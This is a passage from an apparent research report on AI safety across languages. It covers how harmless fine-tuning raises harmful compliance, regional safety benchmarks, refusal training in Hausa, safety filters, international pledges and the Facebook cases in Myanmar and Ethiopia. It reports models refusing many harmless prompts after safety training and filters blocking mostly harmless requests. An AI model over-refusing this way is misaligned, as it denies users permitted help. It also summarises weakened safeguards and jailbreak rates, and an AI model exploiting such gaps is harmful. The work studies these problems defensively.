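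When the researchers removed the Korean examples and trained only on English and Chinese, the Korean rate still reached about 18%, so the Korean examples were not the cause. The rate also rose by 8 to 12 percentage points in Thai, Javanese and Vietnamese, which were not in the training data either, though nobody checked the filter's output in those languages. Random parameter changes as large as those from fine-tuning had no detectable effect, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the weakened safeguards.

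The filter overestimated the damage. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read a selection of answers without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 by the filter's count. One author also read answers and found a smaller rise that could have been due to chance. After fine-tuning, the filter also flagged 5.5 points more of the model's Korean answers to harmless prompts, so it was probably picking up partly on a change in style.

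Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model comply with either more or fewer harmful requests. They fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, translated into nine languages including Hindi, Tagalog and Irish. After training in Portuguese, Google's Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training the same model in English barely changed its compliance in English. Qwen3 0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests after training in every language except Chinese, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, so it may have become a worse model.

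Before fine-tuning, the models usually complied with fewer harmful requests in other languages than in English. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that some of the rise in compliance after fine-tuning may come from the models understanding the language better. If so, fine-tuning could cause more harm without weakening refusals, by removing misunderstandings that had accidentally prevented harmful answers.

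### Regional models beside their originals

These experiments used small models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. Few controlled studies compare real regional models with their originals, and the results conflict.

*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,954 harmful Thai prompts. The models included several general models and versions of them that other developers had adapted for Thai or Southeast Asian languages. The adapted versions were not consistently safer or less safe than the originals. The researchers suspect that the outcome depends on the training data, including whether developers add safety examples and remove harmful text.

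Tests in Indonesian found one clear case of an adapted model doing worse on safety than the original. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on harmful prompts, with GPT-4o judging the answers. Gemma 2 9B gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of the prompts in the main set, compared with 19.3% for SahabatAI, an Indonesian model built on it. But SahabatAI had both more pretraining and its own instruction training, so the comparison can't show whether it lost Google's safeguards or never had them.

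A second comparison in the same study is hard to interpret because the study labels the SEA-LION model inconsistently. The model had an unsafe rate of 13.3%. The results table lists it as a 9-billion-parameter model, but a footnote identifies it as an 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama. If the footnote is right, adaptation probably made the model safer, because Llama 3.1 8B had an unsafe rate of 24.4%. If the table is right and the model was the version built on Gemma 2, adaptation more than doubled the unsafe rate.

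In India, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes Evon v3.3, which scored 5.2 points higher than its starting model on tests in Indian languages and 1.7 points lower in English. It scored 86.5% on a safety test in 12 Indian languages. Without the starting model's score on that test, it is unclear whether adaptation improved or weakened safety.

A forecast that local models will weaken safety worldwide depends heavily on comparisons like these, and there are too few to estimate an average effect or even be confident of its direction.

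### AfriGuard and garbled answers

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest test of African-adapted models. It covers English and ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. For each language, Grok 3 wrote about 500 scenarios set in countries where people speak it, with two harmless and two harmful prompts per scenario. In one scenario, about fake fundraising for refugees in Goma, DR Congo, a harmless prompt is a question about how to register a charity there, and a harmful one is a request for a fraudulent email. Google's translation software translated the prompts, and native speakers corrected and labelled them.

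The researchers gave some of the prompts to ten models and had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the answers. The table gives the models' scores out of 100 for handling risk and for language quality.

| Model | Risk, African languages | Risk, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
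| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B (African-adapted) | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B (African-adapted) | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Qwen3.5 4B and AfriqueQwen3.5 4B are the closest comparison here of a model before and after adaptation. On risk, where higher is safer, the adapted version scored 14.6 points higher in African languages and 8 points lower in English. On this evidence, adaptation improved safety for the people it was meant to serve, although the two versions probably also differed in instruction training. Both adapted models were still far behind the closed models.

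Adaptation could raise the score without reducing the number of harmful answers, by turning garbled answers into proper refusals. The grading rules distinguish a real refusal from what Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance", which resembles the off-target answers in TukaBench and counts as poor handling of risk.

A model can also recognise harmful requests without reliably declining them. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B was the best of the open-weight models at labelling prompts as safe or unsafe, scoring 90.6% in African languages, but it scored only 55.1 for risk when it had to answer them.

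The researchers first tried Claude Fable 5 as the judge, but about 71% of its attempts to grade answers to harmful African-language prompts failed or were blocked. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never had this problem, but it comes from the same company as the top-scoring model. Reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with 87% to 96% of its labels. Agreement in TukaBench was much lower, at about two-thirds, perhaps partly because the AfriGuard reviewers said whether they agreed with a label instead of choosing their own.

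### Safety training in Hausa

Another study from October 2026 shows how misleading a refusal rate can be. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset into Hausa, and people corrected 3,000 of them. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B in two stages.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate good answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

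loss = −log σ(β[log(p_w/q_w) − log(p_l/q_l)])

where p_w and p_l are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, q_w and q_l are the probabilities before this stage, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two answers matters. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls, although the model is now less likely to write the good answer. The method can therefore teach a preference without making the model any more fluent.

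Gemini graded answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts:

| Version | Judged safe on harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| Imitation, corrected examples only | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Imitation, all examples | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| Imitation then DPO, corrected examples only | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
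| Imitation then DPO, all examples | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

The original model looked perfectly safe because it could barely write Hausa. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, for example, it rambled about the shop. Training by imitation taught the model to refuse in understandable Hausa, but also made it refuse many more harmless questions. The extra machine-translated examples reduced that problem and improved the model's Hausa, even though the translations were poor.

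The researchers conclude that DPO teaches a model when to refuse. The table suggests that DPO instead undid most of the first stage. Both DPO versions are close to the original model on every measure, and in the published samples they often gave nearly the same incoherent answers.

The helpfulness scores are also too high. One harmless question asked what *dahu* is, which is a Hausa food made from millet. Two of the trained versions described an organisation instead, and the judge rated both answers helpful and of high quality. The study therefore shows that a few thousand examples can teach a weak model to refuse in readable Hausa, but not that the model became useful.

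### Remedies and their costs

Safety training works better when the model already knows the language. Azmi and colleagues fine-tuned Sailor2, the least safe model in their Indonesian test, on 2,014 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. Its rate of unsafe answers in formal Indonesian fell from 40.2% to 7.0%. The training examples were all in formal Indonesian, but the rate also fell from 39.2% to 9.0% in Javanese and from 35.6% to 9.0% in Sundanese. Scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than a point. However, GPT-4o wrote the safe answers and also graded the results, and the researchers did not test whether Sailor2 now refused harmless requests.

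Training on AfriGuard's own data raised AfriqueQwen3.5 4B's risk score in African languages from 50.5 to 73.9, but its score for cultural understanding fell from 58.2 to 47.8. When the training examples instead had the model label each request before answering it, its risk score dropped to 38.5.

The main expense is usually labor. If correcting one translated example takes five minutes, 3,000 examples take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one full-time worker. Computing can take little time. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies each of 47 refusals from the original model to their training data, which lengthened training on a laptop from about 76 minutes to 82. The share of Korean answers that were flagged ended at about 6%, close to where it started. But the model refused about 15% of harmless English prompts, up from 9.6% originally.

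Consistency training needs fewer local examples. In their review of safety studies, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a version that compares a model's internal representations of the same prompt in several languages. Training penalises differences between them, so that a harmful request in Yoruba affects the model in much the same way as its English translation. Developers need translated prompts but don't have to write example answers in Yoruba. However, the model learns what counts as harmful from English examples, so it may still miss dangers they don't cover.

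Training a model on refusals copied from a stronger model can also weaken its safeguards. The same review describes an attempt that increased successful jailbreaks by up to 16.6 points because some of the copied refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous refusals made the increase smaller.

A filter leaves the main model unchanged, and a small one takes little compute to run. Azime and colleagues built theirs from AfroXLMR, a model with 270 million parameters, and found it competitive with filters up to 30 times larger. But larger filters can do poorly in African languages. ShieldGemma 9B, the larger filter in their direct comparison, scored 53.1% at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, where guessing would score about 50%. The researchers also trained and tested the small filter on the same kind of prompts, so it may do worse with real users.

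*SEA-Guard* (2026) presents a filter for Southeast Asia with 4 to 12 billion parameters and warns against using a 0.5-billion-parameter model because it may flag nothing. The SEA-Guard filter doesn't cover Khmer or Lao.

Safety filters also block harmless requests. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports filters that correctly classify about 84% to 85% of prompts in ten Indian languages, compared with 86% in English. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter is right 84% of the time on both kinds. It blocks 84 harmful requests and 1,584 harmless ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A developer can make the filter less strict, but it will then miss more harmful requests.

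### Do local developers catch more harms?

Supporters of local models can reply that foreign developers overlook some harms altogether, and there is good evidence that general models have such blind spots. Ukarapol and colleagues found that prompts based on Thai culture consistently produced harmful answers more often than general prompts in Thai. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) adds that translated tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

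There is much less evidence that local models do better. SahabatAI gave unsafe answers to 25–45% of prompts about sensitive Indonesian topics such as religion, ethnic groups and traditional practices. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) tested five models on safety questions about India's digital public services, such as its identity system and payment network. The Indian model Sarvam-M scored 100%, but so did Google's Gemma 2 27B. All five scores are multiples of 20%, so the test may have had as few as five questions.

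Local filters have a stronger record. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes LionGuard 2, a filter built for Singapore that covers local categories of harm and Singlish, the city's mixed English. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 tests, and its developers found that adding plain translations to the training data made it worse. A local team may therefore do more good by building a filter for someone else's model than by building its own model.

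Local researchers also disagree about what counts as harm. The Hausa team dropped privacy violations and white-collar crime from its training data because it considered them less relevant to Hausa speakers. AfriGuard, which also covers Hausa, has a privacy category and includes fraud and tax evasion under crime.

Some local categories are political. IndoSafety requires models to refuse requests to support regional separatism. ThaiSafetyBench treats content that might be disrespectful to the monarchy as harmful, and its public version omits those prompts to comply with Thai regulations. A model that declined to discuss either subject could score as safer on these tests, but a user in Papua or Bangkok might reasonably call it censored.

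## Agreements, pledges and precedents on language and AI safety

Companies, governments and charities made several promises in 2026 about how AI should work in more languages, nearly all of them voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, the main law on AI, contains little about language, and the Paris Call, the year's best-known declaration on frontier safety, does not mention it.

| Text | Who is behind it | What it asks about language | Force |
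|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | All member states, by consensus | Take many languages into account in training data | Recommendation |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | European Union | Documents in languages that authorities understand | Binding law |
| African Union AI strategy, July 2024 | African Union | Build datasets in African languages | Guidance to members |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | American and Indian AI companies | Test models in under-represented languages | Voluntary |
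| Frontier Model Forum brief, July 2026 | Industry body | Three tiers of language coverage in tests for extreme risks | Suggestion |
| Language pledge, September 2026 | 60 organisations | AI in their own language for 3.4 billion people within five years | Voluntary |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Governments and AI companies | Nothing | Political declaration |

### The New Delhi commitments

Governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023. The first, at Bletchley Park in England, dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the focus had moved to the effects of AI in everyday use (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Language issues fitted this agenda much better than they had fitted Bletchley's.

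India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on February 19, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as signatories, and the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. It lists no Chinese company, although developers in Africa and Southeast Asia often build on Chinese models.

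Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that, under the first of two commitments, companies help produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. This evidence could also be useful for language if it included the languages people use within each country.

The second commitment concerns testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "clear, albeit nonbinding" requirement and the first of its kind. Companies may choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. One company could therefore comply by translating an English quiz into Hindi, and another by paying nurses in Senegal to write health questions in Wolof.

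Bhatia and colleagues point out that a translated health test may have few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India and rare in much of the West, so they prefer tests that local experts help to write. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project took this approach with Samiksha, a set of tests for which Indian community health workers explained which words patients use and how long they like answers to be. Bhatia and colleagues also want companies to publish their results regularly and to promise not to take legal action against outsiders who test models in good faith.

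It is hard to identify anything companies have done because of the commitment. Anthropic's table of scores in 14 languages is consistent with it, but the company was already publishing one in October 2025, four months before the summit. Its newer system card gives only an average over 42 languages, and neither document reports refusals or harmful answers by language.

India also had more to offer than most countries whose languages AI serves badly. It has a huge market, and at the same summit it joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, as Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports. If India got only a voluntary promise on language, Malawi or Laos would probably struggle to get more by asking alone.

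### Three tiers of languages

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers only the most extreme misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and serious cyberattacks. According to the paper, safety training outside English is rare and limited to a handful of high-resource languages, and most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages.

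Since nobody can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies may need three tiers:

1. Full capability for high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, language family, script and available resources.
2. Basic capability for additional languages.
3. A minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, along with some targeted research.

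Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than this, because an attacker can use any language, including one with few ordinary users. The brief assigns no languages to the tiers, sets no deadline or minimum score, and isn't binding on the Forum's members.

Such a scheme would promise speakers of a third-tier language some protection from harmful answers, but not a useful model. Models could also meet the floor too easily unless testers counted off-target answers separately from refusals.

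In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum cites Zhang and colleagues' study of 16 models as evidence that safety can degrade outside English. This reading is selective, because about a third of the configurations in the study were least safe in English. The Forum's advice that companies check AI judges separately in each language is better supported, as the joint test by government institutes backs it. The Forum also recommends testing the model alone and the finished product separately, to find out whether the model or the filter around it has failed.

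The Frontier Model Forum proposes using a separate baseline for each language when measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Suppose someone searching the web in English could get 40% of the way to making a weapon, and someone searching in Amharic could get 10% of the way. If a model takes either of them to 45%, the uplift is 5 points in English and 35 in Amharic. The larger figure applies only to people who can't read English, though, because anyone else could have searched in English.

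Testers would be hard to find because they need to be fluent in the language and expert in the weapon or type of attack, and export controls may restrict who can see the questions. A company that wanted two testers for each of five fields (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber) in each of 50 languages would need up to 500 people. The Frontier Model Forum suggests working with government AI safety institutes, which can find native speakers and keep the material secure. Most countries with low-resource languages have no such institute, though Kenya took part in the joint test.

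Existing projects are expanding slowly. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers Chinese, French and English. Its developers plan to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, a list that includes no African language.

### A pledge to reach 3.4 billion people

The largest promise came on September 21, 2026. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), 60 organisations agreed on a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in AI to use it "in their own language and voice". The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Mistral, NVIDIA and the OpenAI Foundation. Several developers and services mentioned earlier also signed, including AI Singapore, Sunbird, Lelapa, Sarvam and Digital Green. The list also includes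 one individual, the Italian archbishop Vincenzo Paglia. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on it.

Few governments signed the pledge. Senegal's telecommunications ministry and the British foreign ministry did, along with a few public bodies such as the Ethiopian AI institute. Most of the states whose people the pledge is meant to help have therefore made no commitment under it.

The text of the pledge, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets out four areas of work: open language data, honest measurement of progress, working tools, and safe delivery to users. It also calls for benchmarks that model developers actually use. But it specifies no languages or sums of money and sets no penalty for failure. The partners have given themselves a year to decide how the coalition will run.

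Reaching 3.4 billion people in five years means adding 680 million a year. How ambitious that is depends on what "able to use" means. Meta's speech software already attempts to transcribe more than 1,600 languages, so by a lenient standard the partners could declare success soon. If a chatbot had to answer health questions in Hausa as safely as in English, nobody yet has the tests to show how far away the goal is. A person could also count as able to use AI in Lingala and still be offline. The Gates Foundation acknowledges that electricity, connections and cheap devices also have to improve, which fits the evidence that poor access holds back adoption more than language does.

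It is too soon to judge the results, since less than three months had passed by early December. The coalition's first benchmark will be more informative than the number of people it says it has reached.

### What laws and UN texts require

The AI Act is binding, but its explicit language rules mostly concern paperwork. A company that offers a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must give national authorities documents in a language they can easily understand. A regulator could reasonably read two other duties as covering a hiring tool that misjudges applications in Maltese. Article 10 requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to suit the setting where people will use it, and Article 13 requires instructions to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

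The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate and reduce systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and a 2025 code of practice fills in the details. Neither lists the languages in which companies must test, so a company could argue that testing in English is enough, and the AI Office could disagree.

*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) proposes closing this gap with mandatory assessments of models' capabilities and weaknesses in the EU's 24 official languages. It also recommends research into what the public wants and state support for developing multilingual AI. Compulsory testing would probably have the largest effect, because a company would have to produce a figure for each language, even an embarrassing one. It would not directly help speakers of Khmer or Oromo, though a company that had already built tests for 24 languages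 might find it cheaper to add a 25th.

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed in March 2024, encourages respect for linguistic diversity in training data, particularly for large language models. A Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity followed in July. Both are recommendations. In 2025 the Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states discuss policy, and a scientific panel, which assesses evidence without prescribing policy. The Dialogue's agenda includes the linguistic effects of AI, but it cannot require companies to conduct tests.

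The Dialogue includes countries that other meetings leave out. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries at its first session in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). In a session transcript published by the United Nations, a speaker argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which languages are evaluated. By the speaker's figures, the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and the rest of the world 13.

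The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) calls for datasets in African languages and for AI that suits local needs. It guides member states but doesn't bind them, and it places no duty on foreign companies. China's *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024) favours more diverse training text to reduce bias and protect different civilisations. It offers cooperation to developing countries but doesn't commit Chinese companies to test how their models refuse requests in any language.

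### The Paris Call and the summit in Barbados

In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. By November 23, Macron put the count at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

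*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call as of November 10, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. Some of the developers that matter most to low-resource languages are therefore outside the agreement. Google had among the best results in Southeast Asian languages, and Sunflower is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

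The declaration's signatories promise common methods for evaluating frontier models, outside testing where appropriate, ways to shut models down, and faster warnings about serious incidents. The declaration sets no shared risk limits, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power. It makes no commitment on language. The closest it comes is a wish to make evaluation results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions".

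Two of its provisions could still matter for safety across languages. Signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and if that format had a column for language, it would show gaps in safeguards with little extra work. They also acknowledge the danger of people deliberately removing a model's safeguards, though they want to keep the benefits of open weights. This provision doesn't clearly cover developers who accidentally weaken a model's refusals while training it in Korean or Portuguese.

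Two weeks later, on November 23, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on states to begin discussing a global framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it ready within a year and backed by independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, and help for every country in applying them. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

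The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel released a brief on building AI capacity. The brief, as quoted by allAfrica, found that models "still perform far worse and can be less safe" in languages from Africa to the Caribbean. The panel recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find out where they are unsafe. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity, and participants in Bridgetown suggested regional pools of processors. If states pay for either, the money could support the kind of testing that the voluntary pledges leave to companies.

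Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that a small state should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of buying it. Macron suggested that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to enter markets. Either demand would carry more weight from the EU than from Barbados, because a company loses little by staying out of Barbados's market.

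### When Washington withdrew two models

Five months before Mottley asked for a switch, the United States showed that it already had one. On June 2, 2026, the White House issued an executive order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all non-US nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the Commerce Department's order.

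Although foreign users were the target, Anthropic switched the models off worldwide because it had no way to check the nationality of so many users, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Lawfare, the legal publication that published the article, reported in October that the models returned on July 1 and called the result a licensing system in practice.

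The legal basis was doubtful. US law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this fits a chatbot poorly, because its answers don't exist until the model writes them. The government could have put model weights on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented application of export controls to the mere use of a model.

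In a similar case, OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The order was unrelated to language, and the immediate loss was probably modest because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. In Anthropic's November 2026 figures, switching from its best model to its next best lowers the relative score by 0.5 points in Spanish and 2.2 points in Yoruba. The order may have a larger effect on planning, since it strengthens the case for keeping a downloaded model in reserve, even a worse one.

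### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook in Myanmar is the closest precedent for a technology that spread in a language before its owner could make it safe in that language. By 2018 about 18 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, and for most of them it was effectively the internet. In August 2017 the army had begun a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Posts calling the Rohingya vermin and urging people to kill them had circulated on Facebook for years.

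In early 2015 Facebook had two people who could read Burmese reviewing reported posts, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Reuters found more than 1,000 hateful posts, comments and images still online in August 2018. Software was little help. Facebook's translation tool turned a call to kill every Muslim in the country into a remark about not having a rainbow. Many phones in Myanmar also used a local encoding for Burmese that was incompatible with the international standard, so a filter built for one did not work on text in the other.

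A UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded in September 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for spreading hatred and that the company's response, though improving, had been slow and ineffective. The mission regretted that Facebook would not provide figures on hate speech in the country. Two months later Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR and conceded that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

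Protection then improved. By November 2018 Facebook had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of the country's languages. In the third quarter of that year it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech, 63% of which it had found itself, up from 13% in late 2017. But this percentage covers only posts that Facebook acted on, so it can rise while most hateful posts stay up. If users had written 200,000 hateful posts that quarter, for example, about two-thirds would have stayed up.

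In March 2022, the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook by submitting eight advertisements in Burmese that contained real examples of incitement against the Rohingya. Facebook approved all eight, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone saw them. The sample was too small to show how much incitement Facebook caught overall, but approving every advertisement after years of attention to the problem suggests that the new safeguards had large gaps.

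The victims have received little. Rohingya refugees sued in California in December 2021 for more than $150 billion, and the courts dismissed the case before trial. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concluded that Facebook's algorithms had substantially contributed to the violence, and reported that the company had refused refugees' request to fund a $1 million education project in their camps.

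### Facebook in Ethiopia

Civil war broke out in northern Ethiopia in November 2020. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 showed that, even after its experience in Myanmar, Facebook had no software in 2020 to detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's two largest languages.

By November 2021 the company, now called Meta, had built such software for both languages and could also review posts in Tigrinya and Somali. It reported acting on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia in six months, 98% of which it had found before anyone complained. In June 2022, Global Witness and its partners submitted 12 advertisements containing violent hate speech in Amharic, and Facebook approved all of them. After Meta acknowledged the mistake, the groups submitted two more, which Facebook also approved.

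The most important court case began in Kenya, where a contractor employed moderators for much of Africa. Abrham Meareg sued Meta in December 2022 over the death of his father, an Ethiopian chemistry professor. Gunmen killed his father after Facebook posts named him and made accusations against him. Meareg had reported the posts. He and the other petitioners want the court to order a compensation fund of about $1.6 billion and more moderators for African languages. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over an American company. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear the case, but did not decide whether Meta was at fault.

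Both countries obtained better protection than before, but it was patchy and came after large-scale killing and bad publicity. Germany did better by passing a law in 2017 that threatened social media companies with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to deal with illegal posts. By 2018 Facebook had about 1,200 reviewers at two German centres. It had roughly 30 million users in Germany, so that was about 40 reviewers per million users, compared with 5 or 6 in Myanmar after the improvements. Some of the reviewers in Germany handled other languages, and Facebook had commercial reasons to look after a rich market, so the law doesn't explain the whole difference.

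AI companies have an advantage that Facebook lacked, because some safety training carries over between languages, while a moderator who reads German can't review posts in Burmese. But AI companies can also overlook failures more easily, because a chatbot gives its bad advice in Amharic to one person in private, whereas hateful posts on Facebook were public and journalists could count them.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 makes language gaps in social media moderation partly visible. It requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and how accurate their automated moderation is in each. Platforms therefore have to report on Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not on Burmese or Amharic, which each have tens of millions.

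## Models and scenarios for adoption, local models and bargaining

Forecasts of adoption and negotiations depend on assumptions about how people and governments will respond to better or worse AI. One published study has fitted a growth curve to the spread of chatbots across languages. The adoption rule, the bargaining example and the three scenarios after it are simple illustrations, and their numbers are invented except where a source is named.

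### Speakers covered by a chatbot

Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, estimated how many speakers had a chatbot in their language between 2020 and 2024. They used data on eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. For each date t, they calculated

S_t = Σ P_L × M_L,t

where P_L is the number of people who speak language L, and M_L,t is 1 if at least one chatbot is available in that language and 0 if none is. They then fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off:

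L(t) = A·e^(−B·e^(−C·t))

A is the ceiling that coverage approaches, B sets how late the curve starts to rise, and C sets how fast it rises. The best fit had B = 0.927 and C = 1.31, with time measured in standard deviations from the middle of the period. With these values, coverage is about 3% of its ceiling one standard deviation before the middle, 40% at the middle and 78% one standard deviation after it. If the data points are evenly spaced, the rise from 3% to 78% took about three years.

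Occhini and colleagues compared this curve with those for mobile phones, broadband, personal computers and electric cars. Chatbots had the highest C and the lowest B, which the researchers describe as "hyper-growth" without the usual slow start. But they standardised time separately for each technology. If the phone data covered 40 years, the same C would mean growth eight times slower than for chatbots. B also depends on when the data begin. If the chatbot data began in 2010, they would include ten years of almost no coverage, and the fitted curve would show a slow start.

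The fit explains 87% of the variation (R² = 0.866). This is less impressive than it sounds, because many curves will fit fairly well to a total that mostly rises over a few years.

### Why coverage is not use

The number of speakers covered is a poor guide to how many people use AI. Suppose a country has 10 million people who all speak a local language, and 4 million of them also speak French. Adding up the speakers of each language gives a chatbot available in both a coverage of 14 million, because bilingual people are counted twice. If 10% of the population uses AI, the country has 1 million users.

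The formula also counts a language as covered whether a chatbot writes it fluently or barely at all. If a chatbot already offered Yoruba, the large improvement in Yoruba scores between 2025 and 2026 would not have changed S_t.

Coverage levels off partly because companies start with the biggest languages. Adding 1,000 languages with 50,000 speakers each would add 50 million speakers, fewer than Tagalog alone would add. Coverage can therefore level off just as companies begin to support many more small languages.

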